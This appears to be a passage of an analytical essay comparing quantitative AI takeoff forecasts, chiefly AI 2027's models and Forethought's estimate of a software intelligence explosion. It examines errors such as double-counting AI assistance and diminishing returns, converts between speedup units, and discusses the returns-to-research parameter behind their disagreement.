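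The problem comes from how the model estimates the effect of effective compute on the length of tasks AI can complete. Suppose that task length doubles three times a year at the illustrative laboratory, while AI makes its algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast. Its effective compute then doubles 3.6 times a year. If the model assumes no AI help when it is fitted, it counts only three doublings a year and estimates that each one doubles task length. It then forecasts with the true rate of 3.6, so it predicts that task length will double 3.6 times a year. This is 20% faster than the trend used to fit the model, even though AI hasn't become any more helpful.

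AI Futures Project says the old assumption would have made the model predict an Automated Coder too early. It lists the correction among minor code changes and doesn't say how much the forecast moved as a result. The effect would have been small while AI gave little help, but would have grown with every update.

AI 2027's timelines simulation may contain a small error of the same kind. The 2024 rate of algorithmic progress already included some help from AI, which Jurkovic put at 3–30%. According to titotal, the code uses this guess to start the algorithmic rate at about 1.1 times the 2024 rate. If so, it counts the help twice, which would make algorithmic progress about 10% too fast at the start and total progress about 5% too fast.

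titotal criticizes the starting value for a different reason. Running the formula backwards gives a rate of about 0.6 in 2022, which implies that progress has since become about 66% faster. This is much more than Jurkovic's guess of 3–30%. To make the formula give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start of the simulation, one would have to lower the multiplier for a superhuman coder to 1.17, so that it hardly sped up research at all.

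Lifland and Jurkovic never used the formula to describe the past, so a bad result for 2022 doesn't by itself discredit the forecast. But an AI multiplier below 1 would mean that AI was slowing research down, and there is no reason for the formula to imply this. It does so because of a bug they later reported. They intended only the part above 1 to grow exponentially, in which case the multiplier approaches 1 going back in time but never falls below it. Their correction therefore removes titotal's strange result without requiring a weak superhuman coder.

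### Counting diminishing returns twice

Ideas get harder to find, and a forecast can allow for this in either the human-only years or the multiplier. If it does so in both, it counts the effect twice and predicts progress that is too slow.

Kokotajlo and Lifland include diminishing returns in the human-only years. To estimate the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one, they treat past research as a stock, measured in years of work at the 2025 rate. They assume this stock will be about 10 years when AI matches the company's median researcher. In their main example, people would need five more years to build a superhuman AI researcher, so the stock would grow from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5.

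By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far beyond that, measured in doublings of skill. The stock therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. If ideas didn't get harder to find, a jump twice as large would take only ten years, so diminishing returns account for about nine of the 19.

At a constant multiplier of 25, research that would take human researchers 19 years takes about nine months. If a forecaster also lowers the multiplier to 13, on the grounds that research at this stage is only about half as productive as before, the estimate rises to 17 months. This counts the difficulty twice, because the 19 years already includes the extra time human researchers would need for the harder ideas.

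A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and leave out diminishing returns. Lifland and Jurkovic's original timelines simulation divided months of progress at the 2024 rate by the total speedup. But companies in 2024 were steadily adding researchers and chips, which helped keep up the pace as ideas got harder to find. If AI lets a company make two years of progress in a few months, the company has much less time to add either.

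Suppose the illustrative laboratory needs two ordinary years of algorithmic progress, or four doublings. Dividing by an algorithmic multiplier of 5 gives about five months. But if research effort without AI doubles twice a year and ideas get harder to find at a matching rate, the progress takes a full year.

In May 2025, Lifland changed the simulation to model research labor, compute and accumulated research effort directly. This was the most important change in that update, and it moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder 13 months later in the simpler timelines model and eight months later in the more detailed one.

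Simple division works for Kokotajlo and Lifland's human-only years because they assume a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips. It doesn't work for years of progress at a historical rate, when both were growing.

### Comparing Forethought's forecast with AI 2027

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and AI 2027's takeoff forecast both estimate how fast AI could improve through better software after it automates much of AI research, but they use different units. The Forethought paper estimates how many years of ordinary AI progress could come from software improvements in one year. AI 2027 gives multiples of the speed at which people would improve algorithms.

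Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI that can replace each of a company's researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each working 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labor. In one of their several estimates of the effect, the extra speed makes software improve 5.5 times as fast and the extra copies contribute a further factor of 2.8, for a total of about 15 times. If software and compute contribute equally to ordinary progress, and compute keeps growing at the usual rate, overall progress would be 8 times as fast. One could therefore describe the same AI as a 900x, 15x or 8x speedup.

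The main forecast uses a range of 2x to 32x for the initial speedup of software progress, with a median of 8x. It then simulates whether progress speeds up or slows down from there, with compute held constant. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements will compress at least three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they will compress at least ten years into one.

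Ordinary progress comes partly from growth in training compute, so software has to replace that growth to deliver the same progress alone. At the illustrative laboratory, three ordinary years bring nine doublings of effective compute. Algorithms normally supply two doublings a year, so they would need to improve 4.5 times as fast to supply all nine in one year. If algorithms and training compute normally contributed equally, as Davidson and Houlden assume, algorithms would need to improve six times as fast.

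| Ordinary progress in one year | Probability | Software speedup, share of one half | Software speedup, share of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | 6x | 4.5x |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | 20x | 15x |

"Three years in one" therefore means software progress about as fast as AI 2027's 5x for the superhuman coder, although it sounds slower. The probabilities in the table come from simulations that give software and compute equal shares of progress. If software's share were two thirds, the same software progress would count as more years of ordinary progress, so both probabilities would be somewhat higher. If compute also kept growing, it would add a third to half a year of progress.

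Davidson and Houlden also convert AI 2027's forecast into their own units. AI 2027's median time from the superhuman coder to the superintelligent AI researcher is eight months. They estimate that this gap equals about six years of ordinary progress, based on how the superintelligent AI researcher compares with human experts ranked by ability and on Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute it takes to move up the ranking. They guess that going from the superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence equals another four years, so AI 2027 forecasts ten years of ordinary progress in about 13 months. With equal shares, software improves about 18 times as fast as usual on average.

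The same progress sounds much faster in AI 2027's own units. Its median estimates of how long the work would take with only humans add up to 118 years, and doing that work in 13 months would mean an average multiplier of about 109. Both numbers can be right because they have different baselines. Kokotajlo and Lifland's hypothetical researchers never get more colleagues or chips, so their progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Ordinary progress has had growing supplies of both. AI 2027's later multipliers of 250 and 2,000 therefore shouldn't be compared directly with Davidson and Houlden's view that overall progress won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift.

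Even after the conversion, AI 2027's forecast is more aggressive. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives only about a 20% chance of progress faster than AI 2027's median. The disagreement isn't mainly about the initial speedup. Their median of 8x is higher than AI 2027's 5x for the superhuman coder, which they consider roughly comparable to their automated researchers. However, the 8x is relative to the recent pace of progress, while the 5x is relative to people working at the same stage of research.

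The main disagreement is about how long progress would keep getting faster. This depends heavily on r, the measure of returns to research effort, which is 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate and about 4 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

Davidson and Houlden start from data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They double that figure to account for better capabilities, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make easy discoveries by moving to larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably get worse by 2030.

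So before these reductions, the two groups' numbers are about the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the disagreement mainly to how to count new capabilities, but the three reductions are enough to explain it. The largest reduction is for hardware scale, and the evidence for it is weak. It comes from comparing two estimates of how quickly image-recognition algorithms improved, with doubling times of nine and 16 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume fixed compute, but they judge the human-only times largely by intuition, so it is hard to tell how much they have allowed for the same effects.

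Davidson and Houlden also assume that software can improve only so much after AI automates research. They put the limit at between a million and 10^16 times the efficiency it has at that point, equivalent to six to 16 years of ordinary progress. They treat every number of years in that range as equally likely, so in about 40% of their simulations, software reaches its limit before making ten years of progress, no matter how fast research goes. They call the limit a massive uncertainty, because estimating it involves guessing how much more efficiently an AI could learn than a human brain does. AI 2027's forecast has no explicit limit of this kind.

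Forecasters can also disagree even when they use the same units. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch to estimate the calendar time between AI 2027's milestones. The forecasters' combined median was 0.55 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher and one year from there to the superintelligent AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was 0.3 years for each interval.
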